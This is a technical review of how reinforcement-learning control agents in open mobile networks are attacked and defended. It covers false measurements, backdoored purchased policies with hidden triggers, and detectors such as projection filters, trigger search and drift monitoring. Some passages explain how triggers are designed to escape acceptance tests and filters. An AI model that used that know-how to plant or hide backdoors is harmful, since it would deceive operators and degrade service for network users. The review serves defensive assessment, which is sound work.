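Both kinds of agent depend on the limit the developer chose for B(s). As in testing, this limit should match the attackers the operator has identified, because training with a looser limit may reduce performance unnecessarily.

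### Guarantees and the cost of robustness

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on Atari games, where an attacker could change each pixel slightly. They also calculated the share of actions that no permitted change could alter, which they call the action certification rate. The table gives average scores in two games, with accurate inputs and under a search-based attack.

| Training | Freeway, accurate / attacked | Freeway, certified | Bank Heist, accurate / attacked | Bank Heist, certified |
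|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.0 / 0.0 | 0% | 1,308 / 56 | 0% |
| Adversarial | 25.4 / 0.0 | 0% | 1,126 / 9 | 0% |
| Penalty, search | 33.9 / 23.7 | 0% | 1,245 / 1,006 | 0% |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |

Agents trained with the search kept most of their score, but none of their actions were certified. The Intel Labs result is also uncertified. The agent withstood the attacks that the researchers ran, but a stronger attack might still defeat it. An operator who needs a guarantee should ask for convex relaxation or another certified method, and for the certification rate on its own network layout.

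Even a high certification rate does not guarantee service. If every action in a run has a certificate, the attack cannot alter the run, but one uncertified action can lead the network into states the original run never visited, where its certificates do not apply. In another game, Road Runner, the certification rate was only 47.5% even with convex relaxation. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible to certify the total reward for most reinforcement-learning tasks.

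A test with only one attack can be badly misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot, an ordinary agent kept 97% of its score under one attack and 20% under another. Results also varied between training runs, so they trained at least 15 agents for each of their main PPO comparisons. Intel Labs tested on five network layouts, which checks a different source of variation.

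Training for robustness can lower an agent's performance when nobody is attacking. In the table, the convex version lost 12% of the ordinary score in Freeway and 6% in Bank Heist, while the search version lost under 1% in Freeway and 5% in Bank Heist. But in a harder robot task with 376 inputs, the penalty raised the average score without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. The effect therefore has to be measured for each agent, and game scores are a poor guide to how it will change performance in a mobile network.

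A handover agent will always be somewhat sensitive to false measurements. Suppose an agent that looks only at signal strength transfers a phone from cell A to cell B when B is at least 3 dB stronger, and the reported difference can be wrong by up to 2 dB. An attacker can then reverse the decision for any phone whose true difference is between 1 and 5 dB. Raising the threshold moves this band but does not remove it. To narrow the band, the agent needs other evidence, such as earlier reports or measurements by the base station. Wrong decisions within the band may do little harm if the two cells offer similar service, but they do more if one cell is much busier.

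The limit on false changes in training must also be small enough that the agent still responds to real movement. In *Meta-Learning-Based Handover Management in NextG O-RAN*, Kalntis, Iosifidis and colleagues (2025) found that the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio in an operator's network changed by at least 100% within one second in more than 20% of movements. An agent trained to ignore changes of that size would respond poorly to real ones. RSRP was much steadier, so a developer can set a tighter limit for it.

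### Later work on learned handover agents

The closest later test of robust training is in *RAN-Aware Adversarial Training for Robust Near-RT RIC Handover Control*, a 2026 conference paper by Chakma and Choi. They trained a neural network to predict handover decisions from a sequence of recent measurements. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, this network learns from labelled examples. Their simulated attacker had to keep values within the range of real measurements and avoid sudden jumps, which makes the attack more realistic than one that can change database values freely.

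| | No attack | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover failures | 20% | 37.3% | 32.5% |
| Throughput, Mbit/s | 9.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

Adversarial training removed 28% of the increase caused by the attack (4.8 of 17.3 percentage points) and recovered half of the lost throughput. Most of the wrong decisions occurred where the serving cell and its neighbour were close to the switching margin, as the 3 dB example would suggest. The absolute failure rates are hard to apply to a live network. In the operator's data that Kalntis and colleagues analysed for their 2025 handover controller, even handovers between frequencies, which are riskier, failed only about 0.26% of the time on average.

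That controller, CONTRA, replaces reinforcement learning with several simple learners that run side by side, each adapting at its own speed, and combines their proposals. After every decision, it multiplies each learner's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets how quickly the weights change, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If η = 1 and two equally weighted learners have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, their new weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Using measured signals, CONTRA achieved higher throughput and lower handover costs than reinforcement-learning baselines.

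*Smooth Handovers via Smoothed Online Learning* presents an earlier controller whose performance gap to an ideal controller that knows the future is guaranteed to shrink over time, even if an attacker chooses how the signals change. This guarantee seems stronger than any available for the Intel Labs agent, but it does not protect against false measurements. Both controllers judge their decisions by the signal quality they observe. If phones report false values, the guarantee would apply to the throughput calculated from those reports, and users could get much less. The false values would also affect what the controllers learn, so the harm could outlast the attack.

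Several recent reinforcement-learning agents use other inputs besides RSRP. *Deep reinforcement learning-based optimization of multi-RAT handovers* (2026) criticises the field's heavy reliance on signal strength and describes a deep Q-network that combines measurements from users and from candidate access points. A false report from a phone could then conflict with the other inputs. This helps only if the agent has learned how to respond to such conflicts, so the developer still has to include false reports in training.

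Graph agents have a further weakness that a limit on numerical changes does not address. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for QoS-Aware Load Balancing in Open Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes an xApp that moves phones at the edge of a cell to less busy neighbours. The xApp uses RSRP reports to decide which links belong in the graph, so a false report could add or remove links as well as change their values. A developer who applies the penalty to such an agent should include these structural changes in B(s). The agent moves at most one phone at a time, which limits the immediate effect of a wrong decision.

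An assessor also has to read claims of robustness carefully. *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization* (Salvatori, Vannella et al., 2026) notes that learned controllers can outperform fixed rules on "mobility robustness", which in mobile networks means avoiding failed and unnecessary handovers and is unrelated to attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025) reports tests of a PPO agent with noisy observations, but the noise was random, so these tests are no substitute for testing against a deliberate attack.

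Training can also prepare an agent for real jamming, which the state-adversarial model covers poorly. RSRP reacts too slowly to sudden interference, so a conventional handover command may arrive when the phone can no longer decode it. *Jamming-Resilient Handover Triggering for Programmable 6G Radio Access Networks using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that decides only whether to trigger a handover or wait. It observes the signal-to-interference ratio in coarse steps, the difference between the two cells' signals, and how often data blocks arrive with errors. In simulation, it kept phones connected without extra signalling or ping-pong transfers. The error rate is useful because jamming raises it immediately, but a dishonest phone could falsify it for downlink traffic, where the phone itself acknowledges each block.

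Phones cannot measure how busy a cell is, so detecting false load figures from a cell requires evidence other than phone measurements. *Rogue Cell* (2025) covers an attack that uses false load figures against a traffic-steering xApp.

General reinforcement-learning research has produced more defences since Zhang and colleagues proposed their penalty. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains deep Q-networks to increase the certified radius, the size of change for which a guarantee holds. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) aims for policies that are optimal under the strongest attacker, for both deep Q-networks and PPO. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) presents another method for Q-learning. Before using any of these for handover, a developer would have to repeat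 the Intel Labs comparison on a graph whose size changes as phones come and go, and measure success by the 5th-percentile rate.

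## Checking a purchased policy for hidden behaviour

Only the developer who trains an agent can use robust training. An operator that buys a finished xApp usually gets a policy it can run but not retrain, and a valid signature does not show what the policy has learned. Researchers have recently used network data to test two kinds of defence against backdoors. One filters the observations before they reach the policy, and the other searches for the trigger in a simulator. Both stopped most of the backdoors they were built for, but neither can prove that a policy has no backdoor.

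### How a backdoored policy passes its tests

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy by two conditions:

π_b(· | x) ≈ π_c(· | x)

π_b(· | f(x)) ≈ π_h(· | f(x))

Here x is an ordinary observation, f(x) is the same observation with the trigger added, π_b is the backdoored policy, π_c is a clean policy, and π_h is the attacker's chosen behaviour. Ordinary acceptance tests check only the first condition.

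Longer tests help very little. An agent with a 250 ms cycle makes about 2.4 million decisions per cell in a week. If the trigger pattern occurs by chance once in 10 million observations, a week's trial at one cell has almost an 80% chance of never including it. Even if the pattern did occur, it would cause one bad allocation lasting a quarter of a second, which an engineer would probably attribute to noise.

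The immediate reward can also be misleading. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and then nothing more. The second earns nothing at first and then 1 at every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) with discount factor γ, or 99 if γ = 0.99. Triggering the first action once is enough to raise the reward at that step while losing the agent almost all the reward it would have earned afterwards.

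An attacker needs a trigger that is rare enough not to go off during testing but similar enough to normal traffic to be harder to filter out. The most dangerous triggers are therefore rare combinations of individually normal values. Some triggers extend over several observations, such as a particular series of measurements from one phone, so checking each report separately would miss them.

### Backdoors in the slice agent

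Acting as a dishonest vendor, Lacava and colleagues planted backdoors in the slice agent with 21 possible allocations. They wanted the agent to give the broadband slice 3 PRBs, the smallest allocation available, whenever the trigger appeared in the KPIs. They compared two families of attack from general reinforcement-learning research.

| Attack family | How it changes the training reward | Attack success rate |
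|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | By a fixed amount | Under 1% in every setting |
| SleeperNets | By an amount that it adjusts after each training episode | 90–92% in half of the settings, 1–3% in the others |

An agent that picked among 21 allocations at random would choose the attacker's allocation about 5% of the time. TrojDRL's rate is lower, so the agent had learned to avoid the harmful allocation and the attack barely changed that behaviour.

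Lacava and colleagues could not establish why SleeperNets failed in half of the settings. They suggest, among other explanations, that constant tampering made some policies always choose the harmful allocation, which an ordinary acceptance test would catch. That explanation fits poorly with the low success rates, because such a policy would also choose the harmful allocation after a trigger.

In tests, SleeperNets succeeded about equally often with triggers made of plausible KPI values and triggers made of impossible ones. The controller's input validation should stop the impossible values, but the operator still has to deal with the plausible ones.

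The researchers then ran a poisoned xApp on a near-real-time controller in Colosseum, with a live emulated base station and one device in the broadband slice. The xApp received the trigger in its KPIs. The slice's allocation fell from about 30 PRBs to 3, and the device's throughput fell by 87% on average. About one attempt in eleven failed, so the allocation occasionally jumped back up.

The 87% figure is for one user in one emulated cell, although the paper presents it as a loss of network performance. In a cell with many broadband users, each user's loss would depend on how much capacity they needed.

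During the attack, the queue of data waiting for the device also shrank by about half. The device was receiving its data over TCP, a protocol that slows the sender down when the connection is congested. A short queue normally means a slice has enough capacity, so an operator who monitored only the queues would have seen an apparent improvement.

### Filtering each observation

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter between the KPIs and the purchased xApp that needs no access to the policy's internals. It relies on the fact that KPIs move together. When a phone's signal weakens, for example, the base station switches to a slower, more robust way of encoding data, and throughput drops. Normal observations therefore vary mostly in a few directions, and the filter removes variation in all the others.

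In their tests, an observation is a window of eight KPIs over the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The KPIs are signal strength, signal-to-noise ratio, and the data rate, error rate and encoding scheme in each direction. The defence works as follows:

1. Run the xApp in a trusted test cell, where nobody can insert a trigger, and record the KPI windows. These are the clean rollouts.
2. Calculate the average window, μ, and subtract it from each recorded window.
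3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the data varies along each.
4. Keep the top *d* directions as the columns of a matrix U. Uddin and colleagues kept 20 of the 160. These directions form the "safe subspace".
5. In operation, project each new window *s* onto the safe subspace: ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ). The policy receives ŝ and never sees *s*.
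6. Measure the part that the projection removed, ρ = ‖s − ŝ‖, called the residual. Raise an alarm if ρ is larger than in 99% of the clean windows.

A case with two KPIs shows what the projection does. Express each KPI as its difference from the clean average, and suppose that clean observations lie along the direction u = (0.8, 0.6). The true observation is (1.6, 1.2), which is 2u. Suppose the trigger changes it to (0.4, 2.8). The projection first calculates how far this point reaches along u:

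0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.8 = 2

It then returns 2u, which is the true observation. The table compares this trigger with two others.

| Change made by the trigger | Altered observation | After projection | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, 1.6), at a right angle to u | (0.4, 2.8) | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.0 |
| (−2.0, 0), at a slant | (−0.4, 1.2) | (0.32, 0.24) | 1.2 |
| (−2.4, −1.8), along u | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

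The filter removes the first trigger completely, and the large residual sets off the alarm. The filter does not remove the third trigger, which looks exactly like normal variation and leaves no residual. The slanted trigger may set off the alarm, but the policy still receives a badly wrong observation.

The near-real-time controller can run the projection, which takes about 6,400 multiplications per decision with 160 inputs and 20 directions. The alarm is harder to use because 1% of clean windows set it off at its current threshold, which would mean about 3,500 false alarms per cell per day for an agent with a 250 ms cycle. An operator would need to raise the threshold or require several alarms in a row, and either change would make short attacks easier to miss.

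The clean rollouts also have to resemble the live network. If the test cell never had a crowd leaving a stadium, the filter might treat that traffic as abnormal and remove real information that the agent needs. Uddin and colleagues used recordings from a single scenario with stationary users, which provide little evidence about cells with fast-moving phones.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bharti and colleagues developed the projection defence and proved a limit on the loss. Let V\* be the expected return of the best policy without an attack, and V the return of the filtered policy under attack. With high probability,

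V\* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_(d+1) + … + λ_D) + ε

Each λ is the variance of the clean data along one of the directions the filter discards, and D is the number of inputs. L limits how sharply the policy reacts, so if an observation changes by a distance x, the action probabilities change by at most L times x in total. The last term, ε, covers the error from estimating the safe subspace with a limited number of clean samples.

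The proof divides the loss into three parts. The first is the square-root term, which comes from discarding directions and is present even without an attack. The second is the loss from the trigger, which is zero because projection removes the trigger entirely. The third is the estimation error, which shrinks as the operator collects more clean samples.

Three assumptions support this result:

- The policy acts optimally in all the states that normal operation reaches.
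- The policy reacts smoothly, so that a finite L exists.
- The trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, and the altered observations have a limited average size.

The attacker designs the trigger and so decides whether the third assumption holds. The second assumption is also doubtful. Uddin and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, whose choice can flip after a tiny change in the observation. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), backdoors also typically create sharp local jumps in a model's output, so the output is not smooth.

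Even if all three assumptions hold, this limit is too loose to be useful in practice, like the one for robust training. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, but the theorem's rewards are at most 1 per step, so their discounted total cannot exceed 100. Uddin and colleagues report that when they kept 80 of the 160 directions, the discarded ones still held 0.69 units of "energy". If that figure is the sum of the λ values, the first term is about 8,300 × L, so the limit is informative only if L is below about 0.012. The number of clean samples needed for a given ε also grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million here.

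The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games, and the filtered policy regained its normal score in both despite the trigger. In one game, the trigger used a byte of memory that was always zero in normal play, so it met the third assumption by design. The filter removed information the policy needed when it kept too few directions, and let the trigger through when it kept too many. The operator has to choose *d* by looking for a sharp drop in the variances, which network data may not have.

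*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same filter on two games. In Pong, the filter raised the score under attack from 0.03 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. In Breakout, it lowered the score without an attack by 6%, from 22.9 to 21.5. An operator using the filter would lose some performance in this way all the time, whether or not the policy had a backdoor.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (Bentham's Gaze, 2024) criticises the defence for needing extensive computing time. The work of finding the directions grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so this matters for games, where an observation can have 28,224 pixel values. An observation of 160 KPI values requires less than a five-millionth of that work.

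### Results inside and outside normal variation

Uddin and colleagues used 16,482 KPI windows from the Colosseum dataset. Their agent was a deep Q-network with two actions, one that maintained service and one that harmed it. They planted backdoors using four attack families: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept.

In the main test, the researchers first removed any part of each trigger that lay in the safe subspace. Projection then restored 100% of the lost return for all four families and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful actions. The residual separated altered windows from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that a random altered window scores higher than a random clean one) between 0.98 and 1. These results confirm that the software works, but the test's design largely guaranteed them, as in the first row of the two-KPI example.

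The second test left the triggers unmodified, so their effects on the KPIs overlapped with normal variation. The table shows how much of each trigger's length lay outside the safe subspace, how much remained after projection, and what share of the lost return each defence recovered.

| Attack family | Outside | Remaining after projection | Recovery with projection | Recovery with an autoencoder |
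|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |

The two percentages for a trigger do not add up to 100 because the two parts are perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths add up instead. A trigger with two thirds of its length outside the safe subspace therefore still keeps about three quarters of its length after projection. This explains why recovery collapses so quickly. The 22.1% for SleeperNets is uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper gives 7.5%.

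The alarm also failed for the three families that projection did not stop. Its AUROC for them was between 0.52 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On average, TrojDRL's altered windows even had smaller residuals than clean ones.

An autoencoder, which compressed each window to 24 numbers and then reconstructed it, did much better. Uddin and colleagues trained it only on clean windows, so it tends to reconstruct an altered window so that it resembles normal data. It can also learn curved patterns. For example, if clean observations of two KPIs form a ring, a linear filter has to keep the whole plane, including the empty centre, because the observations vary in both directions. An autoencoder can learn the ring and move a point from the centre back onto it.

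The autoencoder lost roughly an eighth of the normal variation in clean windows. Its average squared error was 0.124, on a scale where each input has a variance of 1. This loss may hardly matter to an agent that chooses between two actions, but it could matter to one that must distinguish between 21 similar allocations. Uddin and colleagues did not test the autoencoder against an attacker who knew about it and designed a trigger to survive reconstruction.

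A small neural network that classified windows as clean or altered reached an AUROC of 1 for all four families, which shows that the altered windows differed from the clean ones. An operator could not simply copy this method, because the classifier learns from labelled examples of both, and an operator who suspects a hidden trigger has no examples of it.

The return in these tests is also a poor measure of lost service. The researchers subtracted a penalty each time the agent chose the harmful action. The return under attack was −4.91 with the largest penalty they tried and −0.16 with no penalty, so the penalty accounted for nearly all of the measured harm. "100% recovery" therefore means mainly that the agent went back to choosing the right one of its two actions. The tests used recorded data, and deployment on a live controller remains future work.

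The rollouts used for calibration must not contain the trigger. When 10% of the calibration windows did, projection still worked against triggers outside the safe subspace, but recovery for BadRL in the second test fell from 99.9% to 0% because the calculation treated the trigger as normal variation and kept it. An operator should therefore collect calibration windows in a shielded cell with its own phones and base station, without equipment or traffic from the vendor.

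The number of windows needed is less clear. Uddin and colleagues report full recovery with a sample of eight, but they call the sample "states" in one place and "episodes" in another. They probably mean eight episodes of many windows each, because eight windows cannot define 20 directions. The default sample of 2,048 windows is a safer starting point. At one window every 250 ms, it takes less than nine minutes to collect, so it would miss most of the daily variation in traffic.

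### Two actions or twenty-one

TrojDRL succeeded every time against the agent with two actions, but less than 1% of the time against the slice agent, which has 21 allocations to choose from. A backdoor in the slice agent has to make it choose one particular allocation over 20 others, many of which earn a higher reward in the same state, while a backdoor in the simpler agent has to overcome only one alternative.

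Besides the number of actions, the two studies differed in their inputs, rewards and amount of altered training data. Lacava and colleagues also trained their agent with PPO, while Uddin and colleagues used a deep Q-network. To find out how much the number of actions matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same.

The simple task may also make the defence look better than it is. With two actions, a filter succeeds if the cleaned observation falls on the right side of a single boundary, even if it is far from the true values. With 21 allocations, the same error could lead the agent to choose 12 PRBs for a slice that needs 36. Researchers who checked only whether the agent had avoided the attacker's allocation would count that choice as a success.

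An operator considering such a filter should test it with the full action set of the xApp it intends to buy, and measure throughput or delay for each slice. The slice agent that Lacava and colleagues poisoned would be a good public benchmark, because SleeperNets is known to work against it. Uddin and colleagues cite the Lacava study but use their own agent in their experiments.

### Searching for the trigger before deployment

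A filter tries to make a backdoor harmless without establishing whether there is one. *Plan2Cleanse* describes a method that looks for the trigger itself. Chen and colleagues treat the search as a game in which an imaginary opponent, for example a phone, tries to make the purchased policy perform as badly as possible. The opponent looks for a sequence of inputs a₁, …, a_T that maximises

E[ r⁻₁ + γr⁻₂ + γ²r⁻₃ + … ]

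where r⁻ is the policy's reward with its sign reversed, so that harm counts as gain.

The number of possible sequences is far too large to try them all. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of sequences and spends most of its effort on the branches that have done the most harm so far:

1. Start a simulated network in a chosen state and pick an input from the suspect phone.
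2. Let the purchased policy respond, and record the reversed reward.
3. Extend the sequence with further inputs. In the network tests, sequences had up to ten.
4. Pass the highest score found later in a sequence back to the inputs that led to it.
5. Choose the next input to try, sometimes at random from the whole range and otherwise close to the most harmful one so far.
6. Replay the best sequences to confirm that they cause harm reliably.

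Step 4 lets the search find triggers that take several steps to work. Suppose one input causes no immediate harm but enables a second that makes the policy lose 5 points. With γ = 0.99, the first input scores 0 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so it ranks above an input that makes the policy lose 1 point immediately and has no later effect.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a network agent in mobile-env, a simulator with several phones and base stations. The agent's policy chose each phone's cell and transmission power. The trigger was a series of signal measurements from one dishonest phone. A search counted as successful if it found a series that disconnected an honest phone whose signal had been stable. The table gives the success rate for backdoors that responded to their trigger almost always, sometimes or rarely.

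| Search method | Almost always | Sometimes | Rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| *PolicyCleanse* | 95% | 48% | 12% |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 94% | 91% | 74% |

*PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier method, trains a second agent to look for the trigger. It did as well as *Plan2Cleanse* on the easiest backdoors and far worse on the others. *Plan2Cleanse* reported no triggers in clean policies, so in these tests it did not mistake ordinary weaknesses for backdoors. The triggers it found were about 30% closer to the real ones than normal input sequences were.

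Detection was harder when phones were near the base station, because a strong signal masked the effect of the trigger. A tester should therefore include phones at the edge of the cell.

A search that finds nothing makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a policy contains a backdoor of the hardest type in the table. If a search that misses 26% of these backdoors finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the search from different random starting points. This helps if the misses are random, but less if a particular trigger is hard to find every time.

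A clean result is no evidence against triggers that the search cannot produce. The network tests varied only what one phone reported, but a hostile xApp could write a trigger into the shared data layer that combines KPIs from many phones. The tester would have to add those KPIs to the search. The search should also maximise the loss for each slice or group of users separately, because a backdoor that starves one slice may lower the total reward only modestly.

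Triggers that work only on an exact match pose a further difficulty. Guo and Huang (2026) report in *PolicyGuard* that *PolicyCleanse* and another search method did little better than chance against what they call hard-coded backdoors. Tree search also relies on partial signs of harm to decide where to look next, and an exact-match trigger may give none. Whether *Plan2Cleanse* would do better against such backdoors is an open question.

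### Replanning after a match

If the search finds a trigger, the safest response is to reject the xApp. An operator that cannot replace it immediately could use the second part of *Plan2Cleanse*, which works during operation. When a phone's measurements come close to a known trigger, the method simulates several alternatives to the policy's chosen action and takes the one with the highest expected return. Otherwise, the policy runs unchanged.

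In the simulator, the interventions kept the average data rate above 95% of a clean policy's level for the two harder types of backdoor. Each intervention took about 26 ms on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which fits into a 250 ms cycle but not into the fastest permitted loop of 10 ms. A controller that serves hundreds of cells might have to handle many interventions at once.

Both parts of the method need a simulator that behaves like the operator's network. Chen and colleagues argue that moderate inaccuracies in the simulator do little harm, because the method looks only a few steps ahead. They tested the network agent in the same simulator they used for the search, so the results do not show how well a trigger search in a digital twin would work for real cells.

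### Watching what the policy does

Two other defences from 2026 aim to detect when a backdoor becomes active. Neither requires the operator to know the trigger, and both were tested on games and simulated contests, not networks.

*PolicyGuard* models the agent's normal behaviour. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to observations and actions recorded during clean runs. Uncertainty is low for combinations similar to the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones, so a sudden rise suggests that a backdoor is active. Guo and Huang report an average AUROC of about 0.86 over seven games, which means that a random clean step looks more suspicious than a random triggered one about 14% of the time. Monitoring an agent that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a day could therefore produce many false alarms.

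*BehaviorGuard* examines the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. Yu and colleagues calculate a drift score at each step:

drift = ½ Σ ((p − m)/σ)²

The sum runs over the actions. For each action, p is its current probability, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean operation. Suppose three allocations have mean probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. If the probabilities change to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, they are 3, 0 and 6 standard deviations from their means, and the score is 22.5. If each were one standard deviation from its mean, the score would be 1.5.

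Yu and colleagues also found that backdoored policies showed unusual drift even without the trigger, because learning the hidden task had shifted their probabilities slightly. If this holds for xApps, an operator could detect a backdoor in an acceptance test without finding the trigger. But recognising unusual drift requires a baseline from clean runs, so a buyer who has only the suspect policy would have to get one elsewhere, for example from an agent trained independently for the same task.

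Their method replaces a suspicious action with the one that was most common at the same time step in earlier clean runs. This may make sense in a game that always starts the same way, but it would be difficult to use in a mobile network. Demand at a given moment can differ completely from one day to the next, so the replacement could itself be a poor allocation.

An xApp normally sends only its chosen setting over E2, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible settings stay inside the software. An operator who wants to measure drift therefore has to require, in the purchase contract, access to these probabilities and an interface for running the policy in its own simulator. The operator can run the trigger search and collect its own clean rollouts without seeing the neural network's weights, so a vendor can allow both and keep its model secret.

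## Detecting false reports while the network runs

Even a sound policy makes bad decisions when given false KPIs, and the platform accepts them from any base station or phone with valid keys. An operator can check KPIs as they arrive and hold back those that look wrong. Published detectors catch most false reports in their own tests, but in a large network some detectors could produce more false alarms than staff could investigate.

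### A cell that attracts phones with false figures

The Rogue Cell study of May 2025 examined a network that includes cells its operator does not fully trust. A company that earns money from the devices its cell serves has a reason to make the cell look better than it is. The company controls the cell, and the cell's reports reach the near-real-time controller over a properly authenticated E2 link, so the company can falsify them without breaking into anything.

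In a testbed with six cells and 50 devices, the cell sending false reports drew 248.5% more devices than it would have with accurate reports, or about three and a half times as many. For example, if it would have served eight devices with accurate reports, it would instead serve about 28. Its capacity would stay the same, so if the devices shared it equally, each would get less than a third of the data rate it would get if there were only eight.

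The traffic-steering xApp in this study acted on a model's predictions of the quality of service that a phone would get from each cell. It was not a reinforcement-learning agent, so the 248.5% figure applies to that predictor, and a reinforcement-learning agent could be easier or harder to mislead.

A handover agent that observes cell load can be attacked through the same reports, because it depends on them too. The defence also applies to this agent, since it examines KPIs before any xApp uses them. If the agent keeps learning and its reward comes from these reports, it would also learn to send more phones to the cell that sends false reports.

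### Comparing a cell with its past and its neighbours

The study's detector, MARRS, uses autoencoders built from long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, so it can learn how KPIs normally develop. MARRS works in five steps:

1. For each cell, an autoencoder compresses a window of recent KPIs and then reconstructs it.
2. A second autoencoder does the same with added context from the other cells.
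3. The detector measures how far each reconstruction is from the reported values.
4. If this error exceeds a threshold, the detector marks the window as suspicious.
5. It takes a majority vote over several windows before it classifies the cell as malicious.

A common measure of the error for a window of n values is

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a reported value and x̂ᵢ its reconstruction. An autoencoder that has learned from honest data reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly.

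The second autoencoder helps detect false reports that look normal on their own. Suppose a cell reports 20% load at six in the evening while its five neighbours report 85%. The cell often has 20% load at night, so the report may look normal against the cell's own history. The second autoencoder has learned how loads in the area rise and fall together, so it would reconstruct a much higher figure.

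The majority vote removes isolated errors. If each window of honest reports had a 5% chance of looking suspicious, and the windows were independent, at least three out of five would look suspicious only 0.12% of the time. Real windows are not independent. For example, a concert near one cell can make several in a row look suspicious. The vote also delays the alarm, and the agent acts on false figures in the meantime.

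MARRS reached an accuracy of 99.2% and an F1 score of 0.978. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. The two scores together give an upper limit on the false-positive rate, the share of honest cases that set off an alarm. Errors made up 0.8% of all decisions, so an F1 score of 0.978 means that detected attacks made up about 17.8%. If every error was a false alarm, the remaining 82.2% of decisions were all honest cases, so the false-positive rate was at most 0.8/82.2, or about 1%.

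Nearly a fifth of the test cases were attacks, and at least 95% of the alarms were correct. Attacks would be far rarer in a live network. If one case in 1,000 were malicious and the false-positive rate were 1%, about nine in ten of the same detector's alarms would be false.

### Checking each device's reports

Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues at the University of Surrey built detectors that evaluate the records of individual devices, whereas MARRS evaluates cells. For *KPI Poisoning* (2025), they emulated three base stations and 50 devices for three hours. Every second, each device produced a record of its throughput, PRBs and packet count in each direction. The simulated attacker controlled a base station or the E2 path and replaced some devices' records with inflated values.

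An LSTM detected between 62% and 99% of the false records. It did better with longer sequences and larger changes. The check took 40 to 50 ms, which would fit within the slice agent's 250 ms cycle but not within the fastest permitted loop of 10 ms.

The detector learned from labelled examples of the attack, so, like the classifier in the backdoor tests, it may miss kinds of change that were not in those examples. Its inputs also included the time and the device's identity, from which it could learn which devices the researchers had attacked and when. An assessor should therefore ask for a test without these two inputs.

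*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later detector, which is faster and more accurate. It ran as an xApp on the open-source controller FlexRIC, with the same number of emulated devices. It examined ten records at a time, detected 98% to 99.4% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of the genuine ones.

They also compared four types of neural network, and all four detected more than 97.9% of the false records. The last column below shows how many devices one detector could check each second if it handled them one at a time.

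| Network | Delay per record | Devices per second |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 ms | 6,700 |
| GRU, a simpler recurrent network | 0.13 ms | 7,700 |
| Transformer | 0.14 ms | 7,100 |
| Convolutional network | 0.05 ms | 20,000 |

The convolutional network was the fastest but raised more false alarms than the two recurrent networks, so the researchers chose the LSTM for their combined test. The LSTM added about 7 ms per reporting interval for 50 devices and 74 ms for 500. At that rate, about 1,700 devices would use up the slice agent's 250 ms cycle. A controller that serves hundreds of base stations would need to run several detectors in parallel or use faster processors.

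The design lets the most time-critical xApps skip the check and read raw KPIs. This keeps them on schedule, but the detector would then not protect an agent with a very short cycle. An operator should find out which path its agent uses.

This detector examines records as they arrive over E2 and writes the accepted ones to a shared database. The operator therefore has to protect the stored records from hostile xApps or check them again when the agent reads them.

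The same framework scans E2 messages for the signatures of known attacks and verifies each xApp's code in memory every few seconds. Neither check would detect a false throughput figure in a well-formed message.

### Combining several tests

An attacker inside the controller can compute small changes to KPIs that mislead a particular model, and these may be harder to find than inflated values. Kakani and colleagues tested such an attack on an open-source testbed. A malicious xApp altered KPIs in real time to mislead a second xApp that used machine learning to detect attacks. One method reduced the detector's accuracy from 92% to 16%, and another reduced it to about 10%.

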